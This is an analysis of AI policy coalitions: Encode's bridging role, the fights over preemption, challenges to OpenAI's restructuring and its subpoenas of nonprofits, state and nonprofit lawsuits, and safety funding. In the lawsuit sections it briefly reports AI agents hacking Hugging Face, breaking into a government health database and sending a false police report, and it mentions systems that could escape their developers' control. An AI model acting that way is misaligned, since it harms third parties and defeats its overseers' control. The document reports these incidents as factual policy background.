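Encode co-sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills and signed three of the four main letters against the 2025 moratorium. It is the clearest example in AI policy of a bridging organization, a group that both harms-focused and safety-focused organizations trust and that gets them to work together. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, believes that some opponents of preemption would never have found each other without active coordination, though much of the evidence for that comes from Encode itself.

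### From bail algorithms to frontier models

Revanur grew up in Silicon Valley and became interested in AI through criminal justice. She told Drollette in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* that she had read a ProPublica investigation into software that courts used to predict which defendants would commit another crime. The software was twice as likely to wrongly predict this for Black defendants as for white ones. In 2020, California's Proposition 25, a ballot measure, proposed replacing cash bail with similar software across the state. Revanur, then 15, gathered 20 or 30 students, many from her own and neighboring schools, to campaign against it. They worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California, according to The Williams Record, her college newspaper.

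Voters rejected the measure by about 13 percentage points. Human Rights Watch and the ACLU had also opposed it, so the students probably didn't decide the result. But the campaign left them with an organization, then called Encode Justice, and allies in civil rights.

Encode Justice turned next to surveillance. In 2021 its members lobbied Congress for a national ban on facial recognition, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* reported. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who was planning school protests with the group to demand a state ban, called its work "very sophisticated". Three local chapters later joined EFF's network of grassroots groups, and the North Carolina chapter lobbied the town of Cary to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance. At its height, Encode Justice had about 1,000 high school and college members in 30 countries.

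Revanur's own fears have changed. She told 80,000 Hours that in 2020 she thought the main danger was that people would rely on software that wasn't good enough, as judges might with a biased bail algorithm. Now she worries that society underestimates what AI can do. Friends had failed to argue her into this view, but she changed her mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in her first year of college and she began using such systems every day. They were so much better than she had expected that she decided to take forecasts of far more capable AI seriously, to avoid being surprised again.

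She gave this account in May 2026, more than three years after the event, but it is consistent with what she said and signed in 2023. That year Encode Justice and nine other youth groups published a letter acknowledging a "growing tension" between present and future risks. Revanur also told Drollette about a chatbot that people had tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, and about drug-discovery software that had designed tens of thousands of lethal chemicals within hours. She said groups like hers were shifting toward such threats without losing sight of present ones. On its website, Encode Justice called the choice between the two false and blamed it on "AI factionalism."

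The organization then gave up its student network. Revanur said volunteers could produce a burst of calls to Congress, but she found it hard to turn their work into laws. She also doubted that she could honestly claim to speak for the public, whose views on AI are varied and often half-formed. The group shortened its name and hired professionals. It still had only three people in October 2025, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). By the summer of 2026, Encode listed ten people on its website. Two of them, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, had worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047. Seve Christian had been the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Jesse Rothman, who manages coalitions, had directed an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy group in the field where Encode began.

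### How Encode works with its allies

An outside group that co-sponsors a bill in California gets a place in the negotiations over its text. Encode's allies therefore know someone who has seen the latest draft and can explain why a clause is there. That makes it easier to settle objections by phone, as Revanur says trusted allies do.

Adam Billen, now one of Encode's two executive directors, leads monthly calls for what Revanur describes as hundreds of allies, and most of the routine work happens there. She counts conservative family groups, Nashville singers, Hollywood actors and mothers who lost children to AI companions among the opponents of preemption. Few of these people have staff who follow Congress's work on AI, so the calls are presumably useful when congressional leaders add a preemption clause to a large bill at short notice. Revanur didn't explain what participants decide on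 the calls, so they may be coordinating closely or doing little more than exchanging news.

Encode also works on its partners' issues. It helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes deepfake pornography a federal crime, and it campaigns on AI companions. A child-safety group that gets Encode's help with its own bills has a reason to support Encode on frontier models, even if the group takes no position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

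Revanur says that Encode lets affected people tell their own stories and doesn't claim to represent them. In the moratorium campaign, it went further and adopted its partners' arguments. In a letter to the Senate, Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and Young People's Alliance wrote about videos that promote eating disorders and self-harm, scams aimed at the elderly, and deepfakes of performers. In a separate statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Encode gave deepfake pornography and fraud as its reasons for opposing the moratorium. Neither text indicated that Encode's leaders also feared losing control of AI.

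Critics consider this a disguise. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile article about "leftist activists", accuses Encode of using child safety to sell HB 286, a Utah bill that also regulated frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It also complains that the bill copied SB 53 almost word for word. The charge of disguise is hard to sustain because the bill openly names frontier developers, and a legislature can protect children and regulate large developers in the same law. But the tactic is risky, because a legislator who has heard only about children may feel misled on finding the provisions on frontier developers, and may then trust the child-safety groups less too.

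Encode limits what it will do for an ally. When a partner asks it to support a child-safety bill, Calvin, its general counsel, always checks how the bill would affect free speech. Revanur gave no example of a bill that Encode had turned down on these grounds, so it isn't clear how strict the check is. The SB 53 negotiations are better evidence of what Encode will not give up, since the sponsors dropped audits but kept the rules on internal use. Encode then lobbied for audits in Illinois, according to its *Our values and priorities*.

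### Three other connecting groups

Economic Security California Action campaigned on economic inequality before it took up AI. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and its director, Teri Olle, has given much the same reason for supporting each. In February 2024 the group argued that people with good ideas could not afford the computing power to pursue them, and that a public cluster, CalCompute, would help check the power of large corporations (Economic Security California Action, 2024). When legislators passed SB 53 the following year, Olle called it a breakthrough and again praised CalCompute for spreading the benefits of AI beyond "a handful of corporations and their investors".

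Supporters of SB 1047 saw this as a trade. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based largely on anonymous sources in the campaign, describes Economic Security as a progressive nonprofit outside the safety movement and supposes that "someone made some kind of deal" to put CalCompute and the safety rules into one bill. This guess fits Olle's statements. In such a trade, each partner wants a different clause and tolerates the other's, so they need less agreement than two groups that support the same rule for different reasons. But a pure trade should have ended when legislators reduced CalCompute to a plan, and Economic Security still came back to sponsor SB 53.

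The group adds an argument for the bill that progressives already believe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contributes access to politicians, including Republicans. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023 to work on both kinds of risk, so it didn't have to move from one side to the other. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) lists three subjects: national security, emerging risks, and current harms such as algorithmic bias.

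Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped with the 2025 letter from 260 state legislators and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers shortly before the Senate voted on the moratorium. A year later, ARI published another letter, in which state lawmakers opposed the Great American AI Act and wrote of their duty to protect children, workers, artists and consumers (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Republican state officials influenced the moratorium vote, so ARI's work with them may have mattered more than another letter from advocacy groups.

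Common Sense Media started with children's media and brings parents and a name that legislators already know. In June 2025, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, ARI, Accountable Tech, Public Citizen and other nonprofits collected more than 60,000 signatures against the moratorium. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, compared AI with social media, and child-safety groups made the same comparison again when they defended SB 53. A parent can accept that comparison without having a view on frontier models. Common Sense Media therefore links the two sides differently from Encode, by bringing its supporters into a shared campaign while keeping its own focus on children.

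### Whether these groups cause cooperation

Encode says on its homepage that it "built and still run[s] the historic coalition" against preemption. This overstates its role, since Demand Progress and the Leadership Conference organized large letters of their own. Revanur said more modestly in her interview that Encode had contributed alongside groups like ARI.

Axios explained the moratorium's defeat the next day without mentioning Encode. Its reporters credited state officials, conservative commentators, religious groups, unions, and more than 100 advocacy groups for consumers and children. They quoted one advocate, Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project, the national organization linked to Olle's group. A short news story can't name everyone, and coordinators often work out of public view, but the story suggests that opposition was already coming from many directions.

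Encode's partners speak well of it, though partners usually do. After Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action announced that it had led the campaign with Senator Wiener, Encode and the "Safe AI Project". The third sponsor's name is the Secure AI Project. The error suggests that the sponsors may not have been in daily contact, though whoever wrote the press release may just have been in a hurry.

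More convincing evidence of Encode's reach comes from a critic. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer skeptical of SB 1047, complained after the veto that Encode had recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union to support the bill. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he said they knew little about catastrophic risk and some dismissed it. Ball had no reason to flatter Encode, though opponents do have a reason to make an alliance look manufactured. However, the union itself also wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Similarly, most of the campaign groups that joined late had signed Encode's letter for SB 53.

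Encode can bring in people who would probably have stayed out of a fight over frontier models, but it is less clear whether it can build a broad alliance where conditions are poor. Encode also worked on Illinois's SB 315, and its staff stood beside Governor Pritzker at the signing. However, no coalition as broad as SB 53's was visible in Illinois after legislators dropped the child-protection rules.

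Other changes made cooperation easier with or without a go-between. Astral Codex Ten's author had expected the political left to reject any alliance with people who fear AI catastrophe, and was surprised by fair coverage of SB 1047 in socialist magazines. One of them, Jacobin, described the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity". The author suggests that leftists had taken the safety movement for a front for technology companies until they saw it fight those companies over a bill. Nathan Robinson, who edits the socialist magazine Current Affairs, said he changed his mind because he had used the new AI tools and found them powerful, much as Revanur had. Neither explanation depends on Encode, but the articles show only a change in mood, and someone still had to invite organizations to act on it.

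Safety groups have also begun making these invitations themselves. The signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful models. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute also signed. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, then helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition has more than 50 member organizations and, like Encode, wants to coordinate its members' work on state and federal policy. In 2023, harms-focused researchers treated FLI as an opponent. If FLI can now approach unions directly, a trusted intermediary is less necessary.

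The evidence fits the limited claim that bridging groups make alliances larger and faster to assemble when the members already have some reason to join. A better test may come soon. By 4 December 2026, Congress had before it three serious bills or drafts on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They judge a draft called the SAFE AI Act the strongest, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block dangerous releases. If preemption stops being a threat, Billen's monthly calls will lose the purpose that drew people to them, and Encode would have to persuade singers and bereaved parents to spend time on a bill about testing frontier models. If they stay, Encode's relationships matter in their own right, but if they leave, fear of preemption was probably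 holding the group together.

### Which side Encode is on

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode looks for ways to "build power for the cause of AI safety". Later in the interview, she used the same phrase about the conservatives, parents and musicians who had united against preemption, so by "AI safety" she may mean more than preventing catastrophe. The phrase therefore may not imply that Encode has picked a side and treats its allies as a means to an end.

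Encode lists preventing AI catastrophe as its first priority, followed by keeping children and families safe online, and then preventing extreme concentrations of power. The list does not include algorithmic bias or police surveillance, which its first members focused on. None of the ten staff biographies mentions a previous job at a civil-rights organization or a union, while several mention AI safety or biosecurity.

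Encode receives money from funders on both sides. Those it names include FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, as well as the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and the Archewell Foundation. It refuses donations from corporations, foreign governments and executives at leading AI companies. Encode's list of funders doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show which side provides most of the money. Fortune reported that OpenAI, which subpoenaed Encode in 2025, complained that the group's funding was not "fully disclosed".

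Encode has also grown apart from its earliest partners. EFF and the ACLU signed only one of the main letters against the moratorium, the Leadership Conference's, which was the only one Encode did not sign. Encode's ties to both organizations probably weakened when it gave up its student chapters, whose local work on surveillance had connected them. No public quarrel explains the distance.

Encode's priorities now make it a safety-focused organization, though it also works on present harms and has unusually good relations with child-safety groups and performers. It no longer connects the safety side to the civil-rights groups it started out with. Demand Progress may be better placed to do that, because the Leadership Conference and DAIR signed its first letter against the moratorium, and Demand Progress's lobbying arm signed the September 2026 letter alongside the main safety groups.

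## Court cases and challenges to OpenAI's restructuring

Allies have to agree on a text before they can lobby for a bill, but a legal complaint requires less agreement. Complainants have to show that a company is breaking a duty it already has, and people with very different fears about AI can point to the same duty. Charity law provided such a duty when OpenAI tried to restructure in 2024 and 2025, and consumer law served much the same purpose in several lawsuits in 2026.

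### Charity law and OpenAI's nonprofit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that was supposed to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company, which it controlled, to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. The company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it.

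The law commits a charity's assets to its stated purpose, so its directors can't transfer them to investors for less than they are worth. State attorneys general enforce this on behalf of the public, who usually can't sue. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, had a say in the restructuring.

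A community foundation and a researcher who fears human extinction could therefore both complain that OpenAI's leaders were taking something that belonged to the public, without having to say which danger from AI was worse. But they could still disagree about the remedy. Groups that cared most about the nonprofit's claim to an enormous fortune wanted independent charities to have the money, while people worried that the company might build dangerous systems wanted the nonprofit to keep control of it.

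### What the campaigns wanted and got

As early as 2024, Public Citizen told Bonta that if OpenAI's nonprofit no longer served its purpose, the state should dissolve it and give the value of its assets to other charities, such as "foundations devoted to artificial intelligence ethics and safety". Both the ethics and safety fields could have benefited from that proposal. Public Citizen pressed Bonta again in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, citing evidence from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, who was by then a competitor.

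Dozens of California foundations, labor groups and community organizations, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, sent Bonta their own appeals in early 2025. They wanted him to determine the value of OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer those assets to independent charities.

Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, took a different position that April in an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". They asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control, arguing that no sum of money could replace that control because the nonprofit's purpose concerned how the most powerful AI is built.

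Encode, which had safety and child-protection allies but no stake in the charity's money, went to court instead, filing a brief in December 2024 in support of Musk's request that a federal judge block the conversion. The judge denied the request in March 2025.

These look more like parallel campaigns than a single plan. If Bonta had moved all the charitable assets to independent charities, OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost the control that the April signers wanted it to keep. Nobody had to settle that conflict while they were all trying to stop OpenAI's first proposal. This fits the earlier account of blocking coalitions.

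In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In September Public Citizen (2025) asked both attorneys general to reject a revised plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. In October they allowed a version of the plan to go ahead after OpenAI agreed to conditions.

| Campaign | Main demand | Result in October 2025 |
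|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Dissolve the nonprofit and fund independent foundations | Refused; the nonprofit survives with a stake of about $130 billion |
| Californian foundations, labor and community groups | Move the assets, at full value, to independent charities | A large stake, but no independent charity to hold it |
| "Not For Private Gain" signers | Keep the nonprofit in control | Granted on paper, with added safety powers |
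| Encode | Block the conversion | The conversion went ahead in a different form |

The safety side did better. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. How effective these safeguards are depends on who sits on the boards, and the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. When the foundation's board members review a release, they would mostly be reviewing a decision they had made as company directors.

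The groups that tried to put the money in independent hands got less, since OpenAI's own directors decide where it goes. The Chronicle adds that the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets. Private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent a year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would spend $1 billion a year on Alzheimer's research, child safety and other causes, Lia Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee. The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation's wealth is mostly shares in one company.

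OpenAI had reason to compromise with attorneys general Bonta and Jennings even without the campaign, because they had the power to sue and OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money. The letters probably helped by showing the attorneys general that both charities and scientists would criticize a lenient settlement.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the attorneys general were deciding, OpenAI used its defense against Musk to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names six of them:

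- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses
- Encode
- the Future of Life Institute (FLI)
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a group of safety-minded lawyers
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The Midas Project also received one. OpenAI had therefore singled out a community foundation and several safety groups for the same treatment.

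*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena asked for his private communications about SB 53, according to his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it. Other demands covered donors and every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

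Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors were behind its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he argued Encode had become part of the case by taking Musk's side early.

Some of these questions were reasonable. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, the Musk Foundation had once been FLI's largest listed donor, and Meta had separately urged Bonta to block the conversion. But six of the seven groups were not involved in the lawsuit, and Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving money from Musk. Calvin's messages about a transparency bill also seem unlikely to show whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a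 subpoena, and some recipients reported that insurers had refused to cover them.

OpenAI kept pursuing the theory, asking Bonta in the spring of 2026 to investigate whether Musk and Zuckerberg were working together against it. Musk had lost his suit by May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

The subpoenas gave organizations with different demands a shared grievance, and groups that hadn't reported receiving a subpoena, such as the Alliance for Secure AI, also criticized OpenAI. There is less evidence that the subpoenas led to lasting joint work. The best candidate is a brief that LASST filed in 2026 with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It defends AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI is challenging the law as a violation of free speech. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an anti-surveillance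 group, promoted the brief in its *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). LASST and its partners argue from consumer protection, comparing the law with ingredient labels and drug warnings, and don't mention extinction. But Gebru and her colleagues had already asked for disclosure of training data in 2023, so harms-focused groups had reason to join even without the subpoenas.

### Consumer law and public nuisance

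Charity law applies only to companies that a charity owns or controls. No charity has owned or controlled Google or Meta, so critics who wanted to sue them turned to laws against deceptive or unfair business practices. They often added a claim of public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms the health or comfort of a community.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, combined harms-focused and safety-focused demands in his case against OpenAI. In June 2026 he alleged that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state also wants limits on collecting minors' data. In September Uthmeier asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued over similar injuries and asked for an order against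 self-improving AI unless OpenAI could ensure that it is aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

These cases show how consumer law can serve both harms-focused and safety-focused organizations. A teenager's injury gives the state a concrete basis for suing, and the state then asks for an order that also covers dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. A judge may still refuse to link the two, since an order against self-improving models does little for a teenager whom an existing chatbot encouraged to hurt himself.

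### The suit of November 12, 2026

Four nonprofits took the argument to the whole industry on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are:

- the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which works on holding technology companies accountable
- Public Citizen
- the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group
- the Alliance for Secure AI

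The Alliance is safety-focused, though it also campaigns on harm to children and runs a website that counts jobs lost to AI, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the legal team, which includes Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder and an organizer of "Not For Private Gain". Eight months earlier, Platkin's firm had sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who said that long conversations with ChatGPT had caused her severe psychiatric injury (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). FLI, the Center for AI Safety and Encode are not plaintiffs, and neither is any civil-rights organization or union. But a lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs, and each has to accept the cost and the risk of losing.

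EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones on the day of filing. They also want the court to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

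1. Letting AI systems recursively improve themselves.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs rely largely on the companies' own conduct and words as evidence. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with OpenAI's July hack of Hugging Face, then describes agents that entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

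The plaintiffs write of the companies' warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." A critic like Emily Bender, who dismisses such warnings, could hardly have joined the suit. The plaintiffs could legally have sued over the hacking alone and left out the forecasts. They chose to argue that catastrophe is likely, which strengthens the case for a freeze but gives up the neutrality that had made the charity complaint so easy for different groups to support. Making this argument commits Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative more firmly than signing September's letter to the Senate did, although quoting executives against themselves is also good tactics.

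### Weak points in the case

The plaintiffs must first show that they can sue. California requires a private plaintiff under this law to have lost money or property. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That may be enough. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue a health insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The groups will need to show that they spent those resources on their existing missions and not on preparing the lawsuit.

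The claim is strongest on hacking, because breaking into computers is already illegal. But computer-crime laws generally require someone to act knowingly, and the companies can reply that nobody told the agents to break in. A 2025 California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy helps the plaintiffs, but they would still have to prove every other part of the violation. No statute forbids building superintelligence or letting AI improve itself, so the plaintiffs depend on nuisance law to challenge those practices. A judge asked to prevent a future nuisance will want proof that the harm is close and likely.

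Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds substantial evidence of safety failures but thinks the case for the order the plaintiffs seek is much harder to make. He objects that they equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, though people use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict with certainty. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI, since regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. The incidents at the start of the complaint that name a company involve only OpenAI or Anthropic, so a judge might reasonably ask why they justify freezing Meta's models.

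The companies can also argue that legislators should decide this. California judges may decline cases under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to make complex policy, and the state legislature had already chosen disclosure over a ban when it passed SB 53. A freeze would also require someone to measure whether a new model is more capable than last November's, and it would not bind developers outside the case. Judging by Law360's headline, *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast*, lawyers were already doubtful in September.

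The plaintiffs could benefit from the case even if they don't win a freeze. If it survives the first motions, they can demand internal documents about safety tests and escapes, much of which California's transparency law leaves confidential. A company might also accept outside oversight in a settlement. After Florida asked for its order in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards, though the summer's hacks were reason enough to pause. Bot Mutiny notes a separate suit accusing four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so a promise they make to the plaintiffs seeking a freeze could be used as evidence in that suit.

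## Funding, company ties and mistrust

Some of the money behind safety-focused groups comes from people and institutions with a stake in AI companies, while harms-focused groups depend more on long-established foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. This funding makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a safety-focused group is working for an AI company, though a group that sues a company is probably not working for it.

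### Where the money comes from

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. The organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave over $1 billion that year across all its causes, which include malaria. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates how much went to AI safety.

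| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |

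Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and they include technical research, so they don't show how much pays for lobbying.

The biggest recent commitment on the harms-focused side is Humanity AI, which ten foundations announced in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists Ford, Mellon and Mozilla among them. MacArthur and Omidyar Network chair the group jointly (Omidyar Network, 2025). The foundations promised the money over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. Their security examples are driverless cars and automated lending decisions, and the list does not mention catastrophic risk. The commitment averages $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough, because Humanity AI also pays for work on schools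 and the arts, and its members may fund harms-focused groups separately.

Few funders support both harms-focused and safety-focused work. Encode's list of funders includes some from each side. The OpenAI Foundation plans to pay for research on model safety and on AI's effects on young people, but a child-safety group that accepts its grants depends partly on OpenAI's success for its funding. None of these funders publicly describes a grant for the two kinds of organizations to campaign together, so shared funding probably explains little of their cooperation.

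Several safety groups have closer ties to the industry. Redwood Research, which supported SB 1047, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient itself owns AI investments and has promised some of the future equity from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a fund that gave more than $5 million to 11 projects. One recipient is Apollo Research, which is building software to catch AI agents that scheme against their users (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

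These ties could soon grow much larger. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity. A nonprofit that hopes for some of that money has a reason to criticize Anthropic less. No one has shown that any nonprofit has done so, and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic a week before the company's shares began trading. Tallinn's priorities are also awkward for AI companies because they include speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches.

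### Whether warnings of catastrophe help AI companies

Harms-focused critics think that safety groups can serve AI companies without taking their money. Gebru and her co-authors complained in 2023 that warnings of catastrophe make the companies' products look more capable. Such warnings may also give companies more power over the law. If the public believes that AI is too dangerous for most people to handle, legislators will ask the few companies that already build it how to regulate it, and those companies can ask for rules that suit them. The AI Now Institute complained that Sam Altman called regulation essential and later lobbied against it, which suggests that a company can get credit for warning people without accepting the rules.

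Safety advocates can answer that they have spent years fighting these companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. The warnings also come from scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who don't run AI companies. This is a good defense of the nonprofits' motives but a weaker answer to the critics, because a sincere warning can still help a company.

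The industry's campaigning is better evidence. Leading the Future, its most expensive political group, promises abundance and argues that regulation would help China and protect established companies from competitors, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The group doesn't warn of catastrophe. If fear of extinction were the industry's best argument for getting its way, one would expect its biggest donors to use it. The critics' argument fits Anthropic much better. Anthropic warns of catastrophe, supports regulation, and sold its shares in a record offering. But the critics would still have to show that Anthropic got better rules or more customers because of its warnings.

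Some mistrust of AI companies doesn't depend on doubting that AI is dangerous. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) mentions insiders' fears of human destruction without dismissing them. But it treats Anthropic's political donations like those of OpenAI's leaders and their investors, as part of more than $180 million that a very small group spent to get its preferred policies. Campaign Legal Center, which works on democracy rather than AI, objects to the donors' power over elections, so a better safety policy from one of them wouldn't resolve its objection.

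### The fear of diluted aims

Some people on the safety side have the opposite worry, that broad alliances will weaken what they ask for. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Sneha Revanur whether a coalition with such different interests ends up asking only for what every member can accept. She also asked whether a weak SB 53 might lead other legislatures to set low standards.

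Revanur called the first concern fair and said that Encode sets firm limits on what it will support. On the second, she pointed out that California's failure to require audits didn't stop Illinois from requiring them. She added that without the state laws, Congress might have offered something entirely voluntary.

The history of SB 53 mostly supports her. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill lost its audits and had its penalties lowered because of concerns from opponents, who were business groups. No harms-focused ally is known to have asked for either change. Allies have had more effect on what safety groups say in public, as in Encode's campaign against the 2025 moratorium.

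### When companies support a bill

Company support helps a bill pass but makes its other supporters wonder what the company got in return. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits. Campaigners may have persuaded the companies, or the companies may have shaped the bills.

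A company that campaigners have influenced should accept duties it used to resist. OpenAI opposed outside audits during the debate over SB 53 and accepted them in Illinois the following spring. Revanur suggested three reasons: employees had noticed the company's lobbying and complained, outside groups had kept up the pressure while remaining willing to talk, and OpenAI's leaders had begun to see that fighting all regulation was failing. OpenAI did change its position, but Revanur was guessing about its reasons, and two of her explanations reflect well on campaigners.

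If companies shaped a bill, its text should shift toward their positions before they endorse it. This also happened in Illinois, where the final amendments to the audit clause drew partly on Anthropic's requests. Campaigners can win an audit requirement while a company helps decide how the audit works.

SB 53 is a less clear case. Legislators made large cuts to the bill in September 2025, and Anthropic supported the result. But according to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed it unless legislators made further changes. The cuts were meant to satisfy these opponents, so they don't show that Anthropic endorsed the bill in exchange for weakening it.

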